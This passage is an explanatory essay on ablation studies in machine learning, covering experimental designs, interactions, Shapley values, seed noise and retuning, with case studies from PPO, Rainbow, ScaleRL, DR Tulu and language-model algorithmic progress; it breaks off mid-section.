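# Ablation studies in machine learning: what they establish and whether rewards can require them

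## What an ablation study is and what its numbers mean

An ablation study is an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a machine-learning system, run the system again, and measure how much its score changes. New systems tend to combine several changes. A team with a better image classifier, for example, may have changed the data, the loss function that the network minimizes during training, and the schedule of learning rates. The classifier's score reflects the combined effect of these changes, and ablation is the standard way to work out which of them improved it.

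In an invented example, a team trains a network to sort photographs into categories, and the network gets 60% of a test set right. Many of the training photographs have wrong labels, so the team adds a filter that removes photographs whose labels look wrong. It also adds a term to the loss function that gives less weight to any photograph whose label conflicts with the network's prediction. The score rises to 71%. The filter and the loss term are *components*, meaning parts of a system or training recipe that can be removed or replaced individually. To find out what the filter contributed, the team retrains the network without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares the new score with the 71%.

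The word "ablation" comes from biology and brain surgery, where to ablate tissue is to remove it. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied it to speech-understanding systems in a tutorial at a 1974 symposium, whose invited papers were published as the book *Speech Recognition* (1975). Engineers had designed each part of a speech system, but they couldn't tell from the design how much any one part added to the system's performance.

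Newell required that the system degrade gracefully, meaning it must still run when a part is missing or damaged. If deleting any essential module, such as the grammar module, crashes the program, the score is always zero and can't show which module contributes more. The usual solution is to replace the module with a simpler one instead of deleting it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of replacing a custom loss with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and rates such replacements as the most rigorous design when a natural simple counterpart exists.

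By the late 1980s the practice had reached machine learning proper. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) borrowed another word from neuroscience and recommended "lesions", which meant running the learner with and without a component and measuring the difference. If the component does not help, Langley wrote, one can safely omit it. That advice is sound for removing one component at a time, but removing two together can badly hurt performance even if neither seemed to help when tested alone.

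### Four designs and an average

The notation v(S) means the average score, over training runs, of a recipe that contains only the components in the set S. The full set of k components is N, so the baseline scores v(∅), the full system scores v(N), and the total gain is v(N) − v(∅).

The *leave-one-out effect* of component i is the score of the full system minus its score with i removed:

v(N) − v(N without i)

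The *add-one-in effect* starts from the other end. It is the score of the baseline with i added, minus the score of the baseline alone:

v({i}) − v(∅)

In a *cumulative ablation* researchers add the components one after another and credit each with the step it produced, v(earlier components plus i) − v(earlier components). The steps always add up to the total gain, because every score in between enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. That makes for a tidy table, but the credit depends on the order of the rows, and the team picks the order. (Terms vary here. Krishnamachari uses "add-one-in" for this cumulative design, so it pays to check what a paper actually ran.)

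In a *full factorial* design, researchers test all 2^k combinations of k two-way choices. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) tested four such choices in the design of a speech system, including whether to work outward from an "island" of recognized words and whether to use context when setting priorities. Paxton ran each of the sixteen combinations on 60 simulated utterances, for a total of 960 trials, and analyzed how the choices affected accuracy, processing time and storage, both separately and in combination.

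The full factorial is the only one of the four designs that measures every *interaction*, the case in which a component's effect depends on which other components are present. For two components A and B the interaction is

I = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The leave-one-out effect of A equals its add-one-in effect plus I, so the gap between the two effects is exactly the interaction. When two components do not interact, the two simple designs agree, and it doesn't matter which one a paper used. Langley expected the most surprising and interesting results in machine learning to take the form of interactions.

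For k components, a full factorial needs 2^k recipes, while leave-one-out needs k + 1. With ten components, that is 1,024 recipes instead of 11. Krishnamachari mentions fractional designs as a compromise, in which researchers run a structured subset of the grid and estimate the main effects and a few chosen interactions.

The *Shapley value* is a way to boil a full factorial down to one number per component. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. Line the components up in every possible order, note the cumulative credit that component i gets in each, and take the average. As a formula, with |S| for the number of components in S:

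φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ) × ( v(S plus i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of the k! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three components, adding i to the bare baseline gets a weight of 1/3, adding it after just one of the others gets 1/6 in each of the two cases, and adding it after both gets 1/3. With two components, the Shapley value is the midpoint between the add-one-in and leave-one-out effects. Shapley values add up to the total gain, as the steps in the cumulative table do, because they average over orders whose steps each add up to that total. They also no longer depend on a choice of order. An exact calculation needs all 2^k scores, but researchers can approximate it by sampling orders at random.

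### Two worked examples

The filter and the loss term in the photograph example are redundant because both deal with wrong labels, so either one alone gives most of the improvement. The network might score 60 with neither, 70 with either one alone, and 71 with both.

Suppose a different team adds a program that rates every training photograph for difficulty and a schedule that uses those ratings to show the network the easiest photographs first. The schedule can't order the photographs without the ratings, and nothing else in the recipe uses them. The network scores 60 with neither part, 60 with either one alone and 70 with both, so the 10-point gain requires both parts.

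| | Redundant parts | Parts that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| A alone | 70 | 60 |
| B alone | 70 | 60 |
| A and B | 71 | 70 |
| Total gain | 11 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 each | 10 each |
| Add-one-in effect | 10 each | 0 each |
| Cumulative, A added first | A 10, B 1 | A 0, B 10 |
| Interaction | −9 | +10 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 each | 5 each |

When the filter and the loss term are redundant, their leave-one-out effects add up to only 2 points of the 11-point gain. A reader who saw only those effects would conclude that the two parts hardly matter. A reader who followed Langley's advice and dropped both, expecting to lose about 2 points, would lose all 11. The add-one-in effects overstate the gain, adding up to 20 points.

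For the parts that work only together, the leave-one-out effects add up to 20, twice the gain, because removing either part loses the whole improvement. The add-one-in effects are zero, which is arguably more damaging in practice, because a team that tests its ideas one at a time would discard both the ratings and the schedule and never find the 10 points. Krishnamachari gives the same warning about one-factor-at-a-time experiments in general, which cannot reveal an advantage that appears only when two factors combine.

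The Shapley values add up to the total gain in both cases, but 5.5 and 5 are almost the same number. Deleting either part alone loses only one point in the first case and the entire gain in the second. Averaging over orders hides this difference, which an engineer deciding what to delete would want to know.

Which number to use depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to simplify a working system needs the leave-one-out effect, while someone with a plain baseline and time for one upgrade needs the add-one-in effect. The Shapley value was devised to divide credit and suits that purpose, but it relies on the convention that every order of adding components counts equally. In the redundant pair, adding the filter to the baseline gains ten points, but removing it from the full system loses only one, so "the filter is worth ten points" is true only as an add-one-in claim. Anyone who wants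 to reward a researcher, human or machine, for correctly stating where a gain came from therefore has to fix the definition before the researcher answers.

### Seeds, retuning and the moment of removal

The scores above are invented, so they leave out the random variation in real scores. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes those random choices. Changing only the seed changes the score a little, and this variation is called *seed noise*.

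Langley argued in a 1988 editorial that a researcher with complete control over the algorithm and an artificial data set does not need repeated observations or statistical tests, apart from exceptions such as the order in which a learner receives its examples. With neural networks, such exceptions have become the normal case. Fixing the seed makes a score easier to repeat but no more typical of the recipe, and Krishnamachari notes that even exact repetition is often impractical on graphics processors.

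If the scores of each version vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ, and the team trains each version n times with independent seeds, the standard error of a leave-one-out effect is σ × √(2/n). When σ is one point and the team trains each version once, the standard error is about 1.4 points. That is larger than the filter's one-point leave-one-out effect, so a single run of each version could easily make the filter look harmful. Ten runs of each version, which Krishnamachari treats as a practical minimum, reduce the standard error to about 0.45 points. Interactions are harder to estimate precisely because each one combines four noisy scores, which gives a standard error of 2σ/√n.

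A big test set is no substitute for more seeds. Testing one trained network on ten thousand photographs gives a precise score for that network, but it is still only one of the networks the training recipe could have produced. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of counting the photographs as ten thousand independent observations *pseudoreplication*. Pairing, which means training both versions on the same seeds and averaging the differences, can help because it cancels out luck common to both. But if the filter throws out a tenth of the photographs, the two versions use up random numbers at different rates and soon have no randomness in common, even though they began from the same seed. Generating the shared randomness once, in advance, and feeding it to both versions prevents this.

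The more components a team tests, the more likely it is to get a false positive. If it ablates twenty useless components and tests each at the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one will appear to have an effect.

Seed noise makes an ablation's result less certain, and hyperparameter tuning can also bias it in one direction. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a team chooses before training, normally by trying several values and keeping the best. *Retuning* means choosing them again for each ablated version, so that it runs at its own best settings. Without retuning, the ablated version runs with settings chosen for the full system, which may suit it less well.

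Suppose a component stabilizes training, which has let the team raise the learning rate, and the full system scores 70. When the team removes the component without changing the learning rate, training becomes unstable and the score drops to 40. With a lower learning rate, the same ablated version would have scored 68. The component's leave-one-out effect is therefore 30 points without retuning and 2 points with it. Both measurements are valid. The first is how much the score drops when the component is deleted from the existing recipe, and the second is how much better a competent team can do with the component than without it. Readers generally want the second figure, but they can't tell which one they have if the paper doesn't mention its tuning.

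Retuning the ablated version can only raise its score or leave it unchanged, provided that the tuning targets that same score and seed noise is small. So any error from skipping the retuning overstates the component's importance.

It is harder to say how large the distortion gets in practice. The best-known evidence concerns whole architectures. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), whose complaints include missing ablations, cites an experiment by Melis and colleagues on language models. A series of published improvements had been credited to complex new network designs. When Melis and colleagues compared the designs under equal conditions, they found that the gains came from better hyperparameter tuning, and that plain LSTMs, a type of network hardly modified since 1997, ranked first. The experiment compared rival designs rather than a system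 with its own ablated versions. Still, if tuning alone can change how designs rank, its effect can presumably exceed a one-point difference in an ablation table.

One remedy is to vary components and hyperparameters together. *ABLATOR* (2023) presents a software framework for running ablations at scale and reports a study of this kind on a Transformer for tabular data. The study varied 6 architectural components, 8 model hyperparameters and 3 training hyperparameters, along with several ways of preparing the data, and evaluated 2,337 models over 11 data sets. Even at only two settings each, those 17 factors make 131,072 combinations for a single data set, so the study could sample only a small fraction of them.

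A researcher must also choose whether to remove the part before training, so that the network learns without it, or after the network has learned to use it. People who study the insides of trained networks mostly want to remove it after training. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes this part of its definition, which requires the ablated model to differ from the original only in the value of the ablated component, because the aim is to interpret that particular model.

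The two procedures can give quite different numbers. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated players who choose repeatedly among four slot machines whose payouts drift over time, and trained models to predict each player's next choice. The ablated part was an input, the record of past rewards, rather than a piece of the recipe, but the same two procedures apply. Xie measured error as negative log likelihood, where lower is better and giving all four machines equal probability scores 1.386. In the condition where the simulated players' preferences depended only on rewards, a fine-tuned LLaMA language model had an error of 0.392 with the rewards available. A version trained without rewards had an error of 0.475. When Xie instead kept the original model fixed and fed it a different player's rewards, the error was 0.586. The error therefore rose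 by 0.083 when Xie trained a new version and by 0.194 when Xie kept the original.

A model trained without the rewards can learn to rely on the pattern of past choices, which the rewards had shaped. A fixed model can't adapt, and here it also received misleading rewards rather than none, so part of the damage comes from the false information. (The LLaMA figures come from one training seed for each version, so the exact ratio is uncertain.) Xie cites an earlier procedure called ROAR, in which researchers retrain the model after each removal to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of testing a model on inputs it wasn't trained to handle.

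To test a claim about a training recipe, researchers have to remove the part before training. Often they can't remove it afterward, because a part such as a loss term or a learning-rate schedule affects the trained network but isn't a component of it.

### Attribution and explanation

With enough seeds, a stated tuning policy and removal at the right moment, an ablation establishes a counterfactual, namely how many points lower this system would have scored without the component on this metric, with this data and at this scale. The result may not hold under other conditions, and the label filter, for instance, would probably not raise the score on a data set with clean labels. A component that raises accuracy may also add too much processing time to be worth keeping. Krishnamachari's list of questions that a clean ablation leaves open includes whether the component would help on another benchmark,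 whether the components work independently, and whether the team could remove something further without harm. The redundant pair illustrates the last question, since removing the second component lowers the score ten times as much as removing the first.

The counterfactual also doesn't explain why the component works. It only attributes a gain, or part of one, to the component. Batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales the signals between a network's layers during training, is an example. The paper that introduced it explained the benefit as a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of each layer's inputs to keep changing as the earlier layers learn. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the paper never specified how to measure that change, and that later work suggests the explanation may be wrong. Other researchers meanwhile repeated the explanation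 as a well-known fact. An ablation could not have settled the matter, because the difference in scores between a network trained with batch normalization and one trained without it is the same whichever explanation is true.

Lipton and Steinhardt go further and call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method", even though they want to see more ablations. The worked examples support their claim, with one reservation.

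Ablation scores are not sufficient to establish why a method works. For the redundant pair, the leave-one-out effects alone are misleading, and a full factorial corrects the attribution. The network scores 60 with neither part, 70 with either part alone, and 71 with both. But these scores fit more than one mechanism. Both parts may help because they keep the network from learning wrong labels, as described above. Or the wrong labels may do little harm, and both parts may help because they also play down correctly labeled but confusing photographs, such as a dog half hidden behind a sofa, which this network learns better without. Telling these explanations apart requires a different experiment, such as correcting the training labels by hand and training all four versions again. If wrong labels were to blame, the baseline should now score much higher and the two parts should add little to it.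 If confusing photographs were to blame, either part alone should still add most of its ten points.

The claim that ablation is "not necessary" for understanding also holds up. Anyone who reads the code can see, without training a network, that a schedule which sorts photographs by difficulty is useless without difficulty ratings. Lipton and Steinhardt mention other routes to understanding, such as robustness checks and close study of a system's errors. In one case they cite, researchers examined a reading-comprehension test built from news articles and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, while only 2% required several sentences. They learned a good deal about what a high score on the test is worth without removing anything from a model.

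A reader can tell from the code that the ratings and the schedule depend on each other, but not that together they add 10 points rather than 2 or none. To support a claim about how much a component contributed, researchers need a run without it.

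## Reinforcement learning recipes: gains that came from unadvertised details

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is one of the most popular algorithms in reinforcement learning, and researchers long credited its success to a clipping rule in its objective. The code they ran also included many other techniques. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained PPO and its predecessor with and without these techniques, and found that the techniques accounted for most of PPO's advantage.

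### PPO, TRPO and nine details in the code

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, which here is a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy-gradient algorithms run the current policy for a while, then raise the probability of the actions that turned out better than expected. The experience this produces is reliable only for judging policies close to the one that collected it, so a large update can make the policy worse even if it looked like an improvement.

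Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, handles this with a constraint. Each update must keep the old and new policies within a fixed KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Enforcing the constraint takes a lot of computation, and PPO, from 2017, was meant as a cheaper substitute. Let r be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

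min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" forces r into the given range. With ε at 0.2, a good action earns no further credit once it has become 20% more probable, so the new policy has less reason to stray from the old one.

OpenAI's standard implementation of PPO also did nine things that the TRPO baselines did not, and the PPO paper barely described them. The code rescaled the rewards, normalized the observations, and clipped the rewards, the observations, the gradients and the updates to the network that predicts future reward. It initialized the weights with a special scheme, sometimes lowered the learning rate during training, and used the hyperbolic tangent as its activation function. Engstrom and colleagues call these "code-level optimizations". Nearly all of them would work just as well in other policy-gradient algorithms, so they are separate components in the sense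 used here.

Their first experiment tested all 16 combinations of four of the nine details: clipped updates to the reward-predicting network, reward scaling, special initial weights and a falling learning rate. With each combination, they trained simulated robots to walk, using five seeds. The highest rewards required reward scaling, the special initial weights and the falling learning rate. They retuned the learning rate for each combination, so a poorly chosen one can't explain the result.

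The other five details didn't fit into the computing budget, and at least one of them seems to matter a lot. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents in a 2021 study and traced most of the variation in results to the initial weights, the falling learning rate, and observation normalization. The 16 combinations had left out observation normalization. The same survey cites a 2022 catalog by Huang and colleagues that lists 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari games, and even a full factorial can't measure the effect of a detail that nobody thought to include.

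The second experiment treated the optimizations as one bundle and tested both TRPO and PPO with and without it. PPO with the bundle was the version people actually used. Each score below is an average over at least 80 trained agents. The last four rows are calculated from those averages.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the optimizations | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
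| TRPO with the optimizations | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the optimizations | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Total gain, TRPO to full PPO | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Shapley value of the PPO algorithm | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Shapley value of the optimizations | 408 | 397 | 288 |
| Interaction | +298 | −52 | −312 |

Full PPO beat plain TRPO on all three tasks. Without the optimizations, PPO scored 56 points lower than plain TRPO on Walker2d and about 90 to 100 points higher on Hopper and Humanoid, but only the Humanoid difference is clearly larger than the sampling error. By Shapley value, the optimizations account for 81% of full PPO's gain over plain TRPO on Walker2d, 84% on Hopper and more than 100% on Humanoid, where TRPO with the optimizations beat full PPO by 224 points.

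So the clipping rule can't be the main source of PPO's advantage on these tasks. How much the optimizations help depends on the algorithm they are added to. They helped PPO more on Walker2d (557 points, versus 259 for TRPO) but helped TRPO more on Humanoid (444 points, versus 132 for PPO). Judging by the reported confidence intervals, both differences are too large to be noise.

The comparison also slightly favors TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best configuration of the optimizations for TRPO and added one more, a schedule for its KL limit, but they ran PPO with OpenAI's standard configuration. Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from the additional tuning.

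They also ran PPO with the optimizations but with ε set so high that clipping never took effect. This version scored 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, close to full PPO. On Walker2d it scored 2,867 against full PPO's 3,292, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The economics survey describes PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full algorithm, which matches the results on Hopper and Humanoid. Clipping may well help on Walker2d, especially since the version without it scored lower even though it had a wider search over configurations.

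Engstrom and colleagues separately measured whether clipping does what its inventors intended, since scores can't show this. At the start of each update the new policy equals the old one, so every ratio r is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. That step can move the policy well outside the permitted range. In their Humanoid runs the largest ratios regularly exceeded 1 + ε, with or without the optimizations. The average KL divergence stayed under control in both versions, but it rose throughout training in stripped PPO, while in full PPO it peaked halfway and then fell. The "auxiliary" details therefore affected how far each update moved the policy, which clipping was supposed to control.

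### Rainbow: six removals from one agent

*Implementation Matters* examined the effects of an algorithm's unadvertised extras. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) had earlier combined six well-known improvements to another algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), and then removed them one at a time. DQN learned to play Atari games by estimating how much future reward each joystick action would bring. It stored past moves and learned from them in random order.

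The six components were:

- *Double Q-learning*, which corrects DQN's habit of overestimating future reward, by choosing an action with one network and valuing it with another.
- *Prioritized replay*, which goes back more often to the memories that the network predicted badly.
- *Dueling networks*, which estimate the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action.
- *Multi-step learning*, which counts several actual rewards (three, in Rainbow) before relying on an estimate of the rest.
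- *Distributional learning*, which predicts a whole distribution of future reward instead of its average.
- *Noisy Nets*, which explore by means of learned random noise in the network rather than occasional random moves.

Hessel and colleagues scored each agent on 57 games, with random play at 0% and a human expert at 100%, and took the median over games. DQN's median was 79%, and Rainbow's was 223%.

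Removing prioritized replay or multi-step learning caused a large drop in the median, and the full agent beat both of these ablated versions in 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning was the next most important component, but the agent did just as well without it for the first 40 million frames and fell behind only after that. Noisy Nets helped overall but hurt in some games. Removing dueling networks or double Q-learning made little difference to the median, because each helped in some games and hurt in others.

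Double Q-learning is a real example of the redundancy described earlier with the label filter and the loss term. Adding it alone to DQN raised the published median from 79% to 117%, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Rainbow's distributional component can only predict returns between −10 and +10, and actual returns were often higher than 10, so the agent underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this cap already counteracted the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct, and that double Q-learning might matter more if the range were wider. Testing this hypothesis would take a run without either component, or one with a wider range.

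Removing one component at a time kept Rainbow's ablation study computationally feasible. A full run took about ten days on one GPU, so training Rainbow and its six ablated versions once on every game comes to roughly 4,000 GPU-days. Training all 64 combinations of the six components would have taken more than 36,000 GPU-days.

Every version of Rainbow used a different optimizer from the original DQN and a quarter of its learning rate. Hessel and colleagues reported both changes but didn't ablate them, so the six removals don't show how much of the 144-point lead over DQN came from these settings. The team also didn't retune the learning rate for each version, which may make some components look more important than they are.

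Later work suggests that Rainbow's settings matter a good deal. In 2019 van Hasselt and colleagues produced a version that learns from far less play. *CURL* (2020), which compared against it, describes that version as essentially a better set of hyperparameters, chosen for performance after 100,000 steps. The ranking of the six components comes from one configuration on one set of games, and Hessel and colleagues described their ablations as applying to "this specific combination".

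### Language models: the ceiling and the speed

Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models. In a typical setup for mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Many of the algorithms descend from PPO and use its clipping rule. They also require many other choices, such as how to average the loss and which problems to skip.

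Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on sorting out these choices. A single score at the end of training mixes up two things, how good the model will eventually get and how fast it gets there. To separate them, they fitted a curve to each run's pass rate R on 1,000 held-out problems as the compute C increased:

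R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B is how steeply the pass rate rises. A component can raise A, or it can change only B and C_mid, in which case a team without it could reach the same pass rate by training longer.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested design choices in two stages, both with an 8-billion-parameter model. The first stage changed one choice at a time in a baseline recipe, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The second combined the better options into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran leave-one-out ablations, each of which switched one choice back to its baseline setting and trained again for 16,000 GPU-hours.

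Adding a design choice to the baseline and removing it from the full recipe, ScaleRL, gave strikingly different results. For example, the software that generates solutions and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, and computing the final layer in 32-bit precision (FP32) reduces this mismatch. Adding FP32 raised the baseline's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from ScaleRL made little difference. The loss function followed the same pattern. Replacing the baseline's PPO-style loss, DAPO, with a newer one, CISPO, raised the ceiling by a large margin, but switching ScaleRL back to DAPO left its ceiling about the same.

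All the leave-one-out versions ended up with similar ceilings. Khatri and colleagues trained the full recipe three times to see how much the fitted ceiling varies by chance, and settled on an error margin of 0.02. The ablated versions stayed within that margin, including those that changed how the loss was averaged, how the advantages were normalized, or how answer length was limited, or that removed the filter for problems on which every attempt got the same result.

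The versions differed mainly in speed. B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO, which means that each doubling of compute divides the ratio of remaining gain to gain already made by about 4.0 with CISPO and 3.4 with DAPO. This difference would save a useful amount of compute if it is real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the ceilings. Khatri and colleagues say that an error margin for B is hard to estimate, and in their longest run B varied between 1.56 and 1.70 depending on which stretch of training they fitted.

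Some changes to the full recipe did raise the ceiling by more than the margin. Training on larger batches and allowing longer answers each raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and a much larger model reached 0.710. The paper is inconsistent about two ways of keeping the generating and training machines busy at the same time. Their ceilings are similar in the main text, but according to an appendix, the choice between them shifts the ceiling.

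Removing either the precision fix or the new loss alone didn't lower the ceiling, but dropping both could be a serious mistake, as with the label filter and the loss term. The baseline had neither, and its ceiling was 0.52. Khatri and colleagues advise keeping both. They report that the precision fix gives large gains with DAPO-style losses, and their ablation on the larger model showed that it helped there too. They also found that CISPO performed about equally well at each clipping limit they tried, whereas DAPO's ceiling depends heavily on the limit, so DAPO's good result inside ScaleRL depends on careful tuning.

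The most likely explanation is that the precision fix and CISPO partly substitute for each other, but neither stage tested that directly. The baseline also lacked several other components and became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its fitted ceiling is a level it might never have reached. Four long runs of the full recipe, with both components, with each one alone, and with neither, would test the explanation directly. Khatri and colleagues had already done all but the run with neither. A full factorial over seven two-way choices would need 128 runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, that is about 2 million GPU-hours, five times as many as their entire study used.

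### Ablating a reward partway through training

The rewards are components too. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long, cited answers to research questions. Most of its reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model wrote for each question and kept updating during training. Smaller rewards encouraged correct formatting, the use of search, and good citations.

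To find out what the citation reward contributed, Shao and colleagues split one training run in two at step 650. Both branches continued to step 1,300 with the same settings, except that only one kept the citation reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, the branch with the reward scored 60.6 and the branch without it 61.2. Shao and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the rubrics rather than the citation reward.

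Branching saves half the compute of the second run and gives both versions an identical start. But both models had already trained for 650 steps with the citation reward, so the experiment shows that the model could do without the reward from then on, not whether it needed the reward at the beginning. Shao and colleagues chose step 650 because clear benchmark gains begin to appear there, which makes a large early contribution from the reward less likely but doesn't rule it out.

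The 0.6-point difference is too small to suggest that the citation reward does harm. The team ran each branch only once, and evaluating its finished model with a different web browser tool moved the average by 0.5 points. The results also varied by benchmark, with the branch without the reward scoring higher on three and lower on one. Given these results, keeping the citation reward in the second half is unlikely to have a large benefit.

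That still doesn't show that the rubrics caused the improvement. If the rubrics also favor well-supported claims, the two rewards may be redundant. Shao and colleagues got more direct evidence from other runs, in which they changed the rubrics. Freezing the rubrics at their initial version lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap grew over time. Replacing the rubric reward with random numbers did worse than both the frozen and the updated rubrics. They write that a full factorial over the smaller rewards was "beyond our compute budget". Their final training run took 27,000 GPU-hours, so testing all eight combinations of three rewards at that length would take 216,000.

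An ablation's result can also depend on which score is used. In one case, a model that skipped the preliminary stage of learning from example answers earned the highest reward during training but did much worse on the benchmarks. Anyone judging that ablation by the training reward would have concluded that the preliminary stage was a waste of effort.

### Labelling unfinished ablations

Researchers with one or two GPUs often can't complete even a leave-one-out table. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed runs and what fixed them, addresses this by labelling every number with an evidence tag. One of its projects is a search agent trained on a five-component reward, and the chapter "The Ablation Ladder" sorts the evidence for the design into proven, partial and still open.

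Two of Verma's findings concern agents trained on only part of the reward. An agent rewarded only for F1, a measure of how well its answer matches the correct one, collapsed, while an agent with several rewards did not. An agent without the behavioral rewards spammed tool calls. The first comparison removes several components at once, so it can't show which of them prevented the collapse. An ordinary ablation table has no row for a run that crashed or never started, so readers may assume that every component in the final recipe contributes to the result. Labels such as "partial" and "open" show where the evidence is missing.

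The labels are Verma's own judgment, and a completed run can still give misleading results. Elsewhere in the book, Verma describes comparing models on an evaluation of 36 samples. The ranking changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

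## Language-model progress since 2012: ablations that explain only part of the gain

Researchers can ablate the progress of a whole field, as well as single systems like Rainbow and ScaleRL, by treating each published innovation as a component. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removing the main recent innovations from a small modern model one at a time. The gains they found fell far short of an earlier estimate of total progress between 2012 and 2023.

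A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. More training compute lowers the loss, and so does a better algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues therefore state the value of an algorithm in compute, as its *compute-equivalent gain*:

gain = (compute the old algorithm needs to reach a given loss) / (compute the new algorithm needs to reach the same loss)

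The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. If the old algorithm needs 6 × 10^15 FLOPs and the new one needs 2 × 10^15, the gain is 3×.

The earlier estimate came from Anson Ho and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient. Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that estimates of this kind infer a rate of progress from the compute, performance and release dates of published models. Because nothing is removed from a model, this method gives a total but no breakdown by innovation.

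### What the small ablations found

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it, whereas the older LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues started from a "Modern Transformer" with about 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one part at a time with its older counterpart and searched for a good learning rate each time.

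Most of the efficiency gains were small. The largest within the Transformer came from normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network in a manageable range. Normalizing before each sublayer instead of after it improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87, and a simpler normalization formula (RMSNorm) added another 9%. The AdamW optimizer was 1.67 times as efficient as plain stochastic gradient descent. Changing the learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%.

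Replacing the whole Modern Transformer with an LSTM gave a gap of 6.28×. Gundlach and colleagues combined this with rough estimates from the literature for three things they hadn't tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many subnetworks on each token, 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The four factors multiply to about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

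Gains of this kind multiply, so they should be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the 6.28× gain accounts for 18% of the 22,000×, and the 60× gain for 41%.

### Multiplying the parts

Multiplying separate gains assumes that the components don't interact. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the gains from the four separate ablations gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain of the Modern Transformer over the Retro version was 1.33×.

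The leave-one-out effects of the four improvements combine to more than the total gain, as with the difficulty ratings and the schedule. An old part apparently does more damage in an otherwise modern model than alongside other old parts. If the improvements overlapped, their effects would combine to less than the total gain, as with the label filter and the loss term.

The size of the interaction is much less certain than its direction. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues note that comparing individual training curves gives 2.7×. The separate ablations mostly lack such fits, so 2.7× looks like the fairer comparison with 3.55×. Using 2.7×, the combined gain from the four parts is 78% of the gain expected from their separate ablations on a log scale, rather than 23%.

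To calculate their historical total, Gundlach and colleagues scale down the separate gains until their product equals the measured combined gain, keeping their proportions on a log scale. With a combined gain of 1.33×, a component that gave 2× in its own ablation is credited with only about 1.17×. This method assigns credit without measuring what each component contributed in combination, and it does not calculate the Shapley value.

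### Gains that grow with compute

Interactions can't explain the gap, since they make the combined gain smaller. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether model size could explain the missing progress. They trained the Modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and the LSTM at eight widths each, producing Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11.2 million. For each design, they took the lowest loss any run reached at each amount of compute, subtracted 1.9 for the part no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the rest.

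The lines for the Modern and Retro Transformers were nearly parallel, as were those for AdamW and stochastic gradient descent. The LSTM's line was flatter, and the LSTM's disadvantage grew from 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4.

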